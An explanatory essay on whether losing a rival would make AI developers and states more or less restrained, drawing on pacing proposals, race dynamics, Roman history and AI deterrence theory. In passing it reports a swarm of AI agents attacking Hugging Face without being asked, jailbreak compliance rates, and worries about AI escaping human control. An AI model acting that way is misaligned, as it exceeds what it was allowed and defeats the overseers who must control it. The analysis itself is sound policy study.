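# Whether losing a competitor makes AI developers and states more or less restrained

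## What restraint means and how a rival can affect it

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, and governments that rely on them, often explain their speed by pointing to a competitor. An executive might say that the company would test a model for longer if nobody else were about to release one as good. A president might say that limits can wait because a hostile state is close behind. Both imply that the leader would show more restraint without the competitor. Many people doubt this. Some expect a leader without rivals to do more with its power because nobody could stop it. Others think the leader's own laws and motives matter far more than its competitors.

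By late 2026 the question was no longer purely hypothetical. In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese advances that were putting pressure on American developers. On November 19, a US Commerce Department rule took effect that requires many data centres outside China to have a licence to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Moonshot, one of China's leading AI developers, expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Another developer, Zhipu, was already late with its flagship model, and a source cited in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* thought the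 new rule could delay it until 2027.

Suppose the delays last and the leaders of Anthropic (the American company behind the Claude models) or OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) become sure that they will. The companies could spend the extra months on testing, or they could train the next model on the old schedule and charge more for it. Officials in Washington would similarly have to choose between writing the safety rules they had put off and giving the armed forces a tool that no other country's military has.

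### Four kinds of restraint

Restraint means building, releasing or using a capability more slowly or less fully than one could, by choice or under a rule one accepts. If Moonshot is slow because it lacks chips, that isn't restraint, and neither is a company keeping a model off the market because it lacks the computers to serve it. From outside, restraint and inability can look the same.

An actor can hold back in the pace of development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this "pacing" and defines it as taking enough time to align and safeguard models, and to let outside evaluators confirm the result, without halting training. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and he later gave an example from his own company. In a post that HotAir reprinted in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least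 six weeks to improve its security and alignment. (Pretraining is the long, expensive phase in which a model acquires its basic abilities.)

Restraint in releasing models is different from restraint in developing them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own, to selected partners but not to the general public. The newsletter ChinaTalk argues in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* that a laboratory that holds finished models back for safety tests isn't pacing, because its capabilities keep growing internally. A company that is very careful about what it sells might therefore take no care over how fast it builds, and its customers wouldn't see this.

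The same model illustrates restraint in use against outsiders, which covers force and cyber operations. A model that finds software flaws can help its owner repair them or break into other systems. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, warns that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. A government that had the model first and left foreign networks alone would be showing this kind of restraint.

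Restraint also applies to how states use AI on their own citizens and how companies use it on their own customers. For a state, the obvious example of a lack of restraint is mass surveillance. A company could take advantage of customers who have nowhere else to go by raising prices or handling their data in ways they dislike. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei thinks democracies should never use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own people, but he considers the same tools legitimate against autocratic adversaries.

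Losing a rival can affect different kinds of restraint differently. A company with a year's lead may well test for longer, but a government with the same lead would not necessarily leave foreign networks alone, since the lead is part of what makes it safe to run an operation against them.

### What competitor pressure is made of

Competitor pressure is the effect a rival has on an actor's choices when that rival could overtake the actor, take its customers or allies, or strike back. It has four parts, which can change independently.

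A rival's closeness gets the most attention. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that when one company moves effort from safety to speed, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's worsens, which gives the others a reason to cut safety too. They call the result a race to the bottom. They also note that in a race with no finish line, where companies simply try to stay ahead, the leader has less reason to trade safety for speed when its lead over the runner-up is bigger. All of this assumes that being first brings an advantage, so even a close rival exerts little pressure where latecomers do just as well.

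The closeness of a rival can be measured in different ways. People usually count the US lead over China in months of progress, whereas Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, compares computing power and gets a ratio of about nine to one. The gap also depends on what the leader does. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream, because they learn from American models and reuse methods that American companies have already proven, so they have less to draw on if those companies slow down.

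The number of rivals matters because a company's lead is its distance from the nearest one. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judged in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier. If OpenAI stumbled, Anthropic's lead would be measured against the next company, perhaps Google or xAI, and whether Anthropic felt secure would depend on how far behind that company was. A leader with no competitors is a special case. Askell and her colleagues expect a company that is certain to be first to invest in safety as far as customers, courts and regulators reward it. But they add in a footnote that if such a company could also keep newcomers out for good, the market would probably reward safety less. Having no competitors can therefore weaken a company's incentive to be careful, even as it removes a reason to rush.

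Retaliation is a rival's ability to respond to the use of a capability with harm of its own. Companies have little of this ability beyond lawsuits and poaching staff. States have a great deal, and it needn't depend on their progress in AI. A nuclear-armed state whose models are two years out of date can still do appalling damage. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States obtained an overwhelming advantage in AI, and complains that arguments for such an advantage treat model capabilities as decisive and neglect manufacturing, energy and alliances. The complaint is fair, because a government could win the race in models and still face an adversary that can retaliate.

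The last question is whether the threat is real or only believed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, says that those who concluded China had caught up were "only half right". Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks that many in Washington are still reacting to that shock. She argues that their fear now rests on China's supply of electricity, engineers and data, most of which do little for frontier models while advanced chips remain scarce. Companies have also encouraged the fear. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Mark Zuckerberg telling the US Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would put American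 firms behind Chinese ones. The article grants that some who talk this way are sincere. A rival's decline relieves pressure only when the people making decisions notice it and believe it.

### How a rival drops out

A rival can stall, collapse, sell itself to another company, lose its supply of chips or agree to limits, and these events don't all relieve the same pressure on its competitors.

| What happens to the rival | How close it is | How many rivals remain | Its power to retaliate | Belief in the threat |
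|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stalls | Gap widens | Same number | Unchanged | May outlast the facts |
| It collapses | Gap to the next rival now counts | One fewer | A state's weapons may survive it | Fades, unless a successor revives it |
| Another company buys it | Depends on the buyer | One fewer | Hardly applies | Shifts to the buyer |
| It loses its chips | Gap widens over time | Same number | Unchanged | Fades if the cut-off looks lasting |
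| It agrees to limits | Unchanged at first | Same number | Unchanged | Fades as far as each side can check |

The effect of a rival's sale depends on the buyer. If the leader buys the rival, its lead grows, but if a third company with more money does, the leader may soon face a stronger competitor than before.

In testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Cutting off that access works slowly, and perhaps not permanently. Chinese developers can recover some of the loss through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by Khaleej Times as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found the practice in mainstream industrial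 use, though it cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. Developers can also turn to domestic chips. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* puts China at least ten years behind in making the best chips, but also reports that DeepSeek was training its next flagship model on hardware from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. A Chinese analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* expects the curbs to speed up the switch to domestic suppliers.

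A rival in this position is weakened for now but may recover with a supply chain that the US government can't restrict. The leader can be patient if it expects its lead to last, but it has a reason to use that lead while it can if it expects to lose it in two years.

An agreement to limits leaves the rival in place and just as capable. Askell and her colleagues stress that companies which agree to keep up their spending on safety can still compete in research. The agreement removes the fear that the other side will exploit one's caution, but only if each side can check on the other. To allow this, Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in the companies, with access like an employee's. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that heavy rules would stifle new companies while established ones could afford to comply. If that is right, an agreement among the leading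 companies would protect them from new competitors while leaving their existing rivals in place.

### Companies and states

AI companies compete with each other, and so do states, and Amodei's plan addresses both kinds of rivalry. Anthropic would first accept the embedded evaluators on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and a limit on pace, and finally their governments would seek terms with authoritarian ones. Company and state leaders split over the plan almost at once in September 2026. The heads of OpenAI, Google's AI laboratory and xAI backed Amodei, while President Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

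If China dropped out, Anthropic and OpenAI would still face pressure from each other and from investors. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, likens their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither company wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. He adds that both were then preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that investors' reactions strongly discourage any slowdown.

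In the reverse case, one American company outlasts all its domestic competitors. It would face less commercial pressure, but its government would still be competing with China. In an older interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei discussed US bills to measure and perhaps restrict AI risks. He called the objection that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct". State rivalry can also lead a government to rush a company's products into service, even if the company has no domestic competitors. A Pentagon directive of January 2026, which Enow discusses in *The 30-Day problem*, requires deployment of the latest models within 30 days of their public release.

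### Three views and how to tell them apart

One view is that rivalry reduces restraint because each side cuts safeguards for fear that the other will. On this view, a leader that loses its rival will use at least part of its lead for safety. Anthropic's policy paper argues that a neck-and-neck race with China would push companies to release sooner and make governments reluctant to regulate. The view is stronger if a leader lengthens its tests or delays a model after its lead has grown, and weaker if the leader keeps up the same speed or finds another rival to worry about. Calls for everyone to slow down together are much weaker evidence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company proposing a slower pace was already ahead, and a general slowdown would have preserved its lead.

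Others hold that rivals keep power in check, because an actor behaves better when customers can leave and victims can retaliate. On this view, a leader without a rival will do more of what it likes, especially to people who cannot fight back. Evidence for this would appear more in how AI is used than in how it is developed. For example, a state might attack more freely once nobody can retaliate, or a company might worsen its terms once its customers cannot leave. A leader that had a weapon nobody could answer in kind and a reason to use it, but did not, would count against the view, unless it held back only because it feared some other kind of retaliation.

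The remaining view is that an actor's restraint comes from its own laws, institutions, culture and interests. On this view, losing a rival changes little by itself, and when two actors lose the same rival, one may become more restrained and the other less. A limit that stayed in force while rivals came and went would support this view. So would two actors with equally secure leads behaving differently in ways that matched differences in their laws or ownership. Evidence against it would be an actor that behaved very differently soon after its rival disappeared, with the same laws and much the same people in charge. Such clear cases are rare, because losing a rival tends to change an actor's laws and leadership too.

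## The view that rivalry wears restraint away

People who blame rivalry for a lack of caution usually attribute it to fear rather than recklessness. In their view, most AI developers would like to be more careful than they are, but fear that a competitor would get ahead if they slowed down. If that is right, a developer with a comfortable lead could be as careful as it already wanted to be.

### How competition cuts into caution

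The argument starts from the fact that caution takes time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that developers of the most dangerous systems need enough time at each stage to make sure that the AI they build next won't destroy humanity, even if AI does most of the safety research. Caution also costs money, according to Askell and colleagues. A careful company pays for more data, longer testing and research into its product's effects on society. It may have to sell a worse product, such as a self-driving car with a speed limit, or give up revenue by refusing to build certain facial recognition systems.

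If a company delays a release to be careful, a rival can release first. The first company to sell a new kind of system may be able to keep its methods secret, hire the few people who know how to build it and win customers who would find it expensive to switch later. A three-month delay could then cost the careful company far more than three months of sales. Askell and her colleagues admit that latecomers may do just as well in AI, and describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases.

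Suppose two companies have equally good models and both would like to test them for three months. If both do, neither falls behind. But if only one tests, the other will have the market to itself for three months. A company that expects its rival to skip the tests has a strong reason to skip them too. Even if it expects the rival to test, it may be tempted to release early and take the customers. So both release early and end up level, as they would have been after testing, but with less safe models. Both would have preferred that they both test. Neither company can solve this collective action problem by being careful alone.

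Officials and executives often reason this way. NDTV Profit's *Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI* quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." It also quotes Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, who says China is pushing ahead because it will never allow any country to dominate AI. Each man justifies his own country's speed by pointing to the other's. According to The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has argued that slowing American releases "even by a month" could put the country's leadership at risk. Someone who believes this is unlikely to agree to three months of tests.

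Askell and her colleagues name five conditions that make it easier for companies to cooperate on safety: they trust each other, they gain a lot if everyone cooperates, they lose a lot if nobody does, they gain little by cheating, and they lose little if someone else cheats. A long lead helps mainly with the last condition, because a company that is a year ahead can spend three months on tests and still be in front if its rivals spend none.

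The argument depends on companies wanting more safety than competition allows. Askell and her colleagues believe that many do, and point out that technology workers have shown they care about how their products affect society. But they also describe reasons for carelessness that have little to do with rivals. Customers often can't tell a safe AI system from an unsafe one, so they won't pay extra for it. And some of the harm from a failure falls on people who never bought the product and may have no way to make the company pay. A company that skips tests for these reasons would probably keep skipping them after losing its last competitor.

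It is also unclear how much time developers lose by being cautious. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* looks at the most discussed American safety bills, California's SB53 and New York's RAISE Act. One of their main requirements is that the biggest companies publish the document that sets out how their models should behave, which can hardly take months. Parrack thinks that a steadier pace might lose no time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months by October 2026, and more care might have avoided some of that delay. If so, companies have been cutting safeguards that would have saved them time. But this argument doesn't apply when a company could safely train a stronger model only after waiting for research that nobody has finished.

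### Slowing by no more than one's lead

According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), Amodei now wants to slow AI development, but in January 2026 he still thought this was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. He had changed his mind by September because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worries that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. With today's models, he believes, even an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers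 intend) could greatly reduce the danger.

He still worries about autocracies, but now treats them as a limit on how far democracies can slow down. According to Bauschard, Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow more than that, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei expects those projects to run risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if nothing went wrong, he says, China would then be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

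A lead is therefore time that a developer can use to slow down before a rival catches up. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind. If American companies worked at half speed while the Chinese ones carried on as before, a six-month lead would last a year. At three-quarters speed it would last two years, but in either case the Americans would have delayed their own progress by only six months in total. Amodei wants a year or two. On these figures the lead is too short for what he wants to do with it, which helps to explain why he asks in the same essay for companies to slow down and for governments to widen the gap.

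Kumari lists the measures Amodei has in mind. The United States and its allies would sell China fewer advanced chips and less chipmaking equipment, stop smuggling, and block remote access to data centres. AI companies would improve their security to prevent theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei thinks these steps could widen the lead over the next three to five years. But the danger he describes could arrive within a year, so American companies would have to manage with roughly their current lead during the period that worries him most.

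Democracies may be able to slow down by somewhat more than their lead, which is the limit under Amodei's rule. Chinese developers rely on American work, and ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without it. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would probably slow down too, and the lead would shrink more gradually.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic argued for a bigger American lead in a policy paper published in May 2026, four months before its chief executive's essay. It put the lead at "at least several months" and said that quick action could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The paper describes two versions of 2028, the year by which the company expects AI systems to be powerful enough to transform society.

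In one scenario, the US government has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and made distillation harder for Chinese companies. Democracies have the best models and set the rules for how people use them. In the other, the US government has done nothing, and Chinese companies have used American chips to catch up with or overtake the Americans. Authoritarian governments then shape the rules and use the best models to automate repression. Anthropic thinks its preferred scenario is realistic because China is so short of computing power. It cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

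Besides warning about a neck-and-neck race, the paper argues that American companies are more careful than Chinese ones. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results of safety evaluations as of 2025. When a US government centre used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures might be a good reason to prefer an American lead, but they concern differences between developers and don't show that either side would behave better if the other fell behind.

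In an interview after DeepSeek's breakthrough, ChinaTalk asked Amodei how he could warn about races and also support export controls, which are a way of winning one. He replied that the two "aren't really opposed", because he worried about the United States and China being equally matched. On this reasoning, a race is more dangerous the closer it is, and a government can make it safer by helping one side pull well ahead.

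Some advocates of an American lead were already arguing in 2024 that a country two months ahead would have no margin for safety and would rush through the most dangerous stage of development. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months at a critical point, or move much of its computing power from building stronger models to making them safe. They also expected rivals to accept a safety agreement once they knew they couldn't win. Amodei's version of the argument is more cautious about how to secure that margin. He wants outside evaluators and agreed limits on pace, and doesn't leave the decision to whoever is in front.

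### Leading by example

Amodei has another reason for wanting careful companies in front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he describes what he calls a race to the top, in which companies copy each other's good practices. For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He has seen something similar with customers and the press.

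He believes this works to some extent for any company, but that the leader can pull the others up "with more force". He also admits that a company that stays in front speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic releases a stronger model to keep its influence, its competitors have a stronger model to beat. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission, though he concedes that it has made many mistakes. This is the company's account of itself, and what Anthropic has done when ahead is a better test of it.

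The race to the top also fits awkwardly with the rest of the view. It works because companies compete for the same engineers and customers. A company with no competitors would have no rivals to push toward better practices and much less reason to worry about engineers turning it down. Amodei calls competition's downward pull "very real" and thinks its upward pull can counteract it. If he is right, losing a rival would weaken both pulls.

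### Being able to hold back and choosing to

Much of what Amodei and Anthropic say about leads concerns what a lead permits. A developer that is a year ahead can spend some months on safety without being overtaken. This is close to arithmetic, and even people who doubt the leader's intentions can accept it. The claim that the leader will actually spend the months that way is much stronger, but people often infer it from the first.

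According to The Patriot Post, President Trump responded to Amodei's essay by saying that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. He agreed that "we could put guardrails", but dismissed the people asking for them as negative forces warning of things that won't happen. He treated the lead as something to protect. He might think differently if the lead were two years, but he didn't name a size at which he would slow down.

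A lead produces restraint only if the rival was what kept the leader from being careful. Trump's remarks suggest that he also doubts the danger, and a bigger lead over China wouldn't change that. The leader must also believe it is ahead and expect to stay there. Someone who thinks a single month could be decisive will probably never feel far enough ahead.

The leader must also prefer safety to the other things it could do with its margin, such as getting further ahead, earning more from its customers or giving its armed forces a new weapon. Even Anthropic's summary of its preferred scenario has democracies adopting AI faster, and doesn't mention developing it more slowly. Amodei seems aware of the problem. He writes that "we must make wise use of the time we gain" from pacing, and wants that time to go into alignment research.

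Whoever has the lead must also be able to decide how to use it. No single company would control a two-year American lead over China, and Anthropic and OpenAI would still be competing with each other. Amodei's proposed agreement on limits among companies in democracies would ease this problem. But he notes that some such agreements would be legally difficult without government support, so the companies can't simply decide to share the lead among themselves.

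According to The Decoder, Amodei wants new laws, and perhaps a US constitutional amendment, to protect civil liberties from governments that might use AI against their own people. He fears that a handful of people could run an army of drones without needing anyone else to cooperate. A lead over China would not stop them. His proposals don't rely on leaders choosing restraint, and someone who thought leaders were restrained whenever they felt safe would have less reason to ask for such laws.

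### Whether trying to lead speeds up the race

Critics object that a country can't get a safe lead without making the race worse. Gao says China is pushing ahead to prevent anyone from dominating AI, so an American attempt to dominate gives it a reason to push harder. Transformer argues that the story of a race with China has already distorted the debate about AI rules in both countries and made cooperation harder. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the country out of global decisions about the technology.

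Bauschard raises a worse possibility, that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage. He cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics, a research group, warned of this. He writes that Americans may think of a large lead as a cushion, but to China it could look like "a closing window".

Defenders of the lead can reply that a country can extend it without speeding up, because chip controls and better security slow the rival down. Parrack argues that these measures would let the United States keep its lead while developing AI below full speed. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. It could therefore match the Chinese company's pace with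 a fraction of its computers and use many of the rest for safety and security. If it instead used twice as much computing power for research as the Chinese company, its lead would still grow.

This depends on China staying short of chips and not stealing the technology it can't build. The Patriot Post points out that smugglers still get chips into China and that Chinese companies can rent computers abroad. Parrack calls his analysis preliminary and warns that AI companies aren't on course to protect themselves against state-backed spies. He adds that China could wipe out much of the American lead overnight by stealing the weights of a leading model.

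His reply is a good answer to the charge that leading requires speed, but it is less useful against Bauschard. China could feel just as threatened by a lead that came from chip controls as by one from faster research, and perhaps more so, since the controls are aimed at China. Anthropic, by contrast, expects safety talks to go best when the United States is far ahead. So far there is only a little evidence for this. In September 2026, with the United States ahead and its chip controls in force, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline may well be useful, but it wouldn't require either country to slow down.

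## The view that rivals keep power in check

An old line of thought holds that the powerful behave well largely because they fear someone. On this view, a leader that permanently defeats its rivals loses one of its main reasons for restraint. By contrast, people who want a large American lead usually trust the United States to use it well, or hope that new laws will make it do so.

### Rome without Carthage

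The Roman historian Sallust gave the best-known version of this view in the 40s BC. Rome had competed for more than a century with Carthage, a trading power in what is now Tunisia, until a Roman army destroyed the city in 146 BC. In a passage published in English by the National Constitution Center, Sallust praises earlier Romans for living frugally, keeping faith with their friends and forgiving injuries instead of avenging them. He says they kept power "more by the Influence of Favours than of Fear". After Carthage fell, in his telling, greed and ambition took over. According to War on the Rocks, Sallust linked Rome's declining civic spirit to the loss of *metus hostilis*, or fear of the enemy, and thought the damage reached almost every part of its domestic and foreign policy.

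After Carthage fell, Rome fought Jugurtha, a North African king, but *Sallust, Jugurtha, and the Metus Hostilis* argues that in Sallust's account he never inspired the same fear as Carthage. In that account, the Romans kept failing against him because they had lost their sense of who they were. If Sallust was right, a rival has to be dangerous to keep power in check.

Later writers credit a senator, Scipio Nasica, with foreseeing the problem. While Cato the Elder kept demanding the destruction of Carthage, Nasica kept urging the Senate to spare it. Plutarch says Nasica wanted fear of Carthage to act as a bridle on an unruly people. In Diodorus's fuller account, Nasica argued that this fear would make Romans live in harmony and govern their subjects fairly, but that without it they would fight each other and their officials' greed would make the allies hate them.

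Historians have good reasons to doubt both stories. Diodorus wrote about a century after the debate, and Plutarch about two and a half centuries. Both knew that Rome had since fought destructive civil wars, so they or their sources could easily have credited Nasica with more foresight than he had. Polybius, who knew leading Romans of the time, describes senators worrying about finding a pretext for war that would satisfy foreign opinion, but the surviving parts of his account don't include Nasica's argument.

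Sallust's date for Rome's decline is doubtful too. Livy traces the decline to 187 BC, when an army came home from Asia with a taste for luxury. Rome could also be brutal while Carthage was still standing. In 167 BC its soldiers reportedly enslaved 150,000 people in Epirus, in north-western Greece. Conquest brought Rome enormous wealth and gave its generals long commands, which might explain the civil wars even without the fall of Carthage.

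### Unbalanced power in modern theory

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz reached a similar conclusion without relying on moral decline. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he argued that states have no government above them to protect them, so each must worry about what a stronger one might do. Even if the strongest state behaves moderately, the others can't be sure it always will. The strongest state faces no serious threat and can largely choose where to intervene. Waltz expected other states to restore the balance eventually, by arming themselves or forming alliances, but he didn't think his theory could predict when.

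Nuno Monteiro, another political scientist, argued in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that a world with one great power gives that power reasons to fight weaker states, and gives weaker states reasons to fight each other. He was responding to colleagues who thought such a world would be peaceful because nobody could challenge the leading state. He agreed with them that it has no wars between great powers.

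If a small state has a dispute with the United States and no other great power will protect it, nobody can hold the Americans to a promise not to attack. The small state therefore has a strong reason to seek nuclear weapons, and the Americans have a reason to attack before it gets them. Monteiro pointed out that the United States had been at war for more than half of the years since the Soviet collapse, although this alone doesn't show that the collapse caused the wars.

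In this example, war can break out even if the leader sincerely wants to leave the small state alone, because the leader may have no way to prove it.

### Retaliation

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the same problem for AI. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way against everyone, indefinitely. They aren't sure such an advantage is possible, but they think adversaries who feared it might attack to prevent it.

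A government can usually make a promise more believable by ensuring that it would lose something by breaking it. For example, it can promise in public, so that other countries will trust it less if it breaks its word. But this works because governments expect to need each other again, and a state with overwhelming power might not. Losing a sum of money that seems large now might also seem trivial after AI had transformed the economy. And the people who made the promise could leave office, or change their minds once they had the power to break it.

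Making a sacrifice in advance doesn't solve the problem either. A government that planned to crush its rivals later would gladly make one, because it would gain even more than a peaceful government from avoiding an attack now. Patell and Guest see more hope in arrangements that would return a deposit to the United States only if it kept its promise, or in AI systems that refused to help destroy another state. Both are untested, and outsiders would find it hard to check that no other AI system existed. But rivals who doubted that the United States would get such an advantage, or would want to use it against them, might need much less reassurance.

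Nuclear weapons show what a leader stands to lose when its rival can hit back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula for the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and I is what the attacker loses by acting at all. Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. If the strike has an even chance of working, the prize must be worth more than 102 to justify attacking. If the enemy has hidden its missiles and the strike has only a one in ten chance, the prize must be worth more than 910. The risk of retaliation therefore outweighs almost any realistic prize.

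The paper argues that this protection disappears in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). It assumes that whoever first builds an AGI it can control will completely dominate everyone else, leaving the losers no means to retaliate. The conclusion depends on this very strong assumption.

According to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, the winner of the race to AGI won't rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and if AGI undermines deterrence, every country is in danger whoever wins, because states will take great risks to keep their ability to strike. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks that even superintelligence (AI that is better than humans at everything of strategic importance) would struggle to disable a whole nuclear arsenal. States can keep their launch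 systems off any network, and an attack by tiny drones might still leave dozens of warheads working.

Weaker opponents can also resist without nuclear weapons. Mateusz, a researcher writing for Convergence Analysis, points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far more powerful than its opponents but still couldn't install or keep the governments it wanted. So a rival would lose its power to deter only if the state collapsed or AI made its weapons useless.

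### Coalitions and the freedom to go elsewhere

If no single state can stand up to the leading one, several together might. In AI, they could pool their chips and researchers, refuse to sell the leader equipment it needs, or insist on common rules. If the United States were the leader, even its allies might join. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that allies would have good reason to be alarmed if a country let AI systems design their own successors with little human oversight, because an AI that escaped control would threaten them as well.

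But a coalition needs something to bargain with. China has chips, factories and capable models, so other countries that object to American behaviour have a possible partner. Without China, the country they wanted to restrain might also be their only supplier of advanced AI. Much like Monteiro's small state, they would then have nobody to turn to.

A rival can also give a leader a reason to accept rules. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. The treaties and inspections that followed arose from competition between two hostile powers that both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The United States also benefited more directly, because limits on the number of weapons let it pursue better ones at lower cost. Without the Soviet Union to bind, it would have had less to gain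 from such agreements.

Drexel doubts that either country will build a lead in AI that the other can't overcome, because Chinese developers have tended to trail by only months. He wrote this in June 2026, before Amodei warned that AI had begun to speed up its own development. If that continues, a gap of a few months could matter much more.

Customers and allies can restrain a leader more simply, by no longer buying from it. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* describes countries replacing American technology with local products, even ones that aren't ready, and attributes this to poorly explained export controls and to trade disputes. American companies and officials have a reason to treat foreign customers better if those customers can buy elsewhere.

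Switching can become impractical long before the last competitor disappears. If the second-best model is two years behind, a customer that switches gives up two years of progress, so the leader has less reason to treat it well. The alternative may also be worse in other ways. Drexel warns that cheap Chinese models are spreading abroad, along with "smart city" systems that bring surveillance. A foreign government could use these technologies to escape American pressure and then spy more effectively on its own citizens.

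### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

These checks apply mainly to how a leader uses its power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes one that would apply earlier, while the leader was still building the technology. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

On this view, a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence fears that the rival will use the system to dominate it, or will lose control of the system and endanger everyone. It can respond by sabotaging the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of possible attacks, from hacking and corrupting models to destroying data centres or chip factories, and compares them to the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme. A government that expects such attacks has a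 reason not to try to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this situation could become stable if states made their threats clear and could see enough of each other's projects.

To threaten sabotage, a country needs spies, hackers and perhaps missiles, but it doesn't have to be good at AI. Delaney suggests that Russia might have more reason than China to carry out sabotage, because it has no other way to compete. So if Chinese developers fell far behind, the threat would remain and might grow.

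Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that MAIM lacks some advantages of nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas a country can approach superintelligence through many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Its rivals may not know what is happening inside a data centre. Sabotage may only cause a delay, and the threat of it may not be believable. In 2018 the United States said that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American dominance rather than attempt sabotage.

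Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on stopping a project early, so it doesn't require the saboteur to survive an attack and then strike back. It can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. They propose drawing the red line at the point where large numbers of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. They add that vague threats can also deter, since no one has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid even though the United States hasn't said exactly how it would respond.

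Timing is a harder problem. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis asks what would have to change for the plan to meet the usual conditions for deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja report his worry that fully automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. They answer that most projections say this would take months to years. If it happened faster than projected, rivals would have to act much earlier, when the danger was less obvious and an attack harder to justify.

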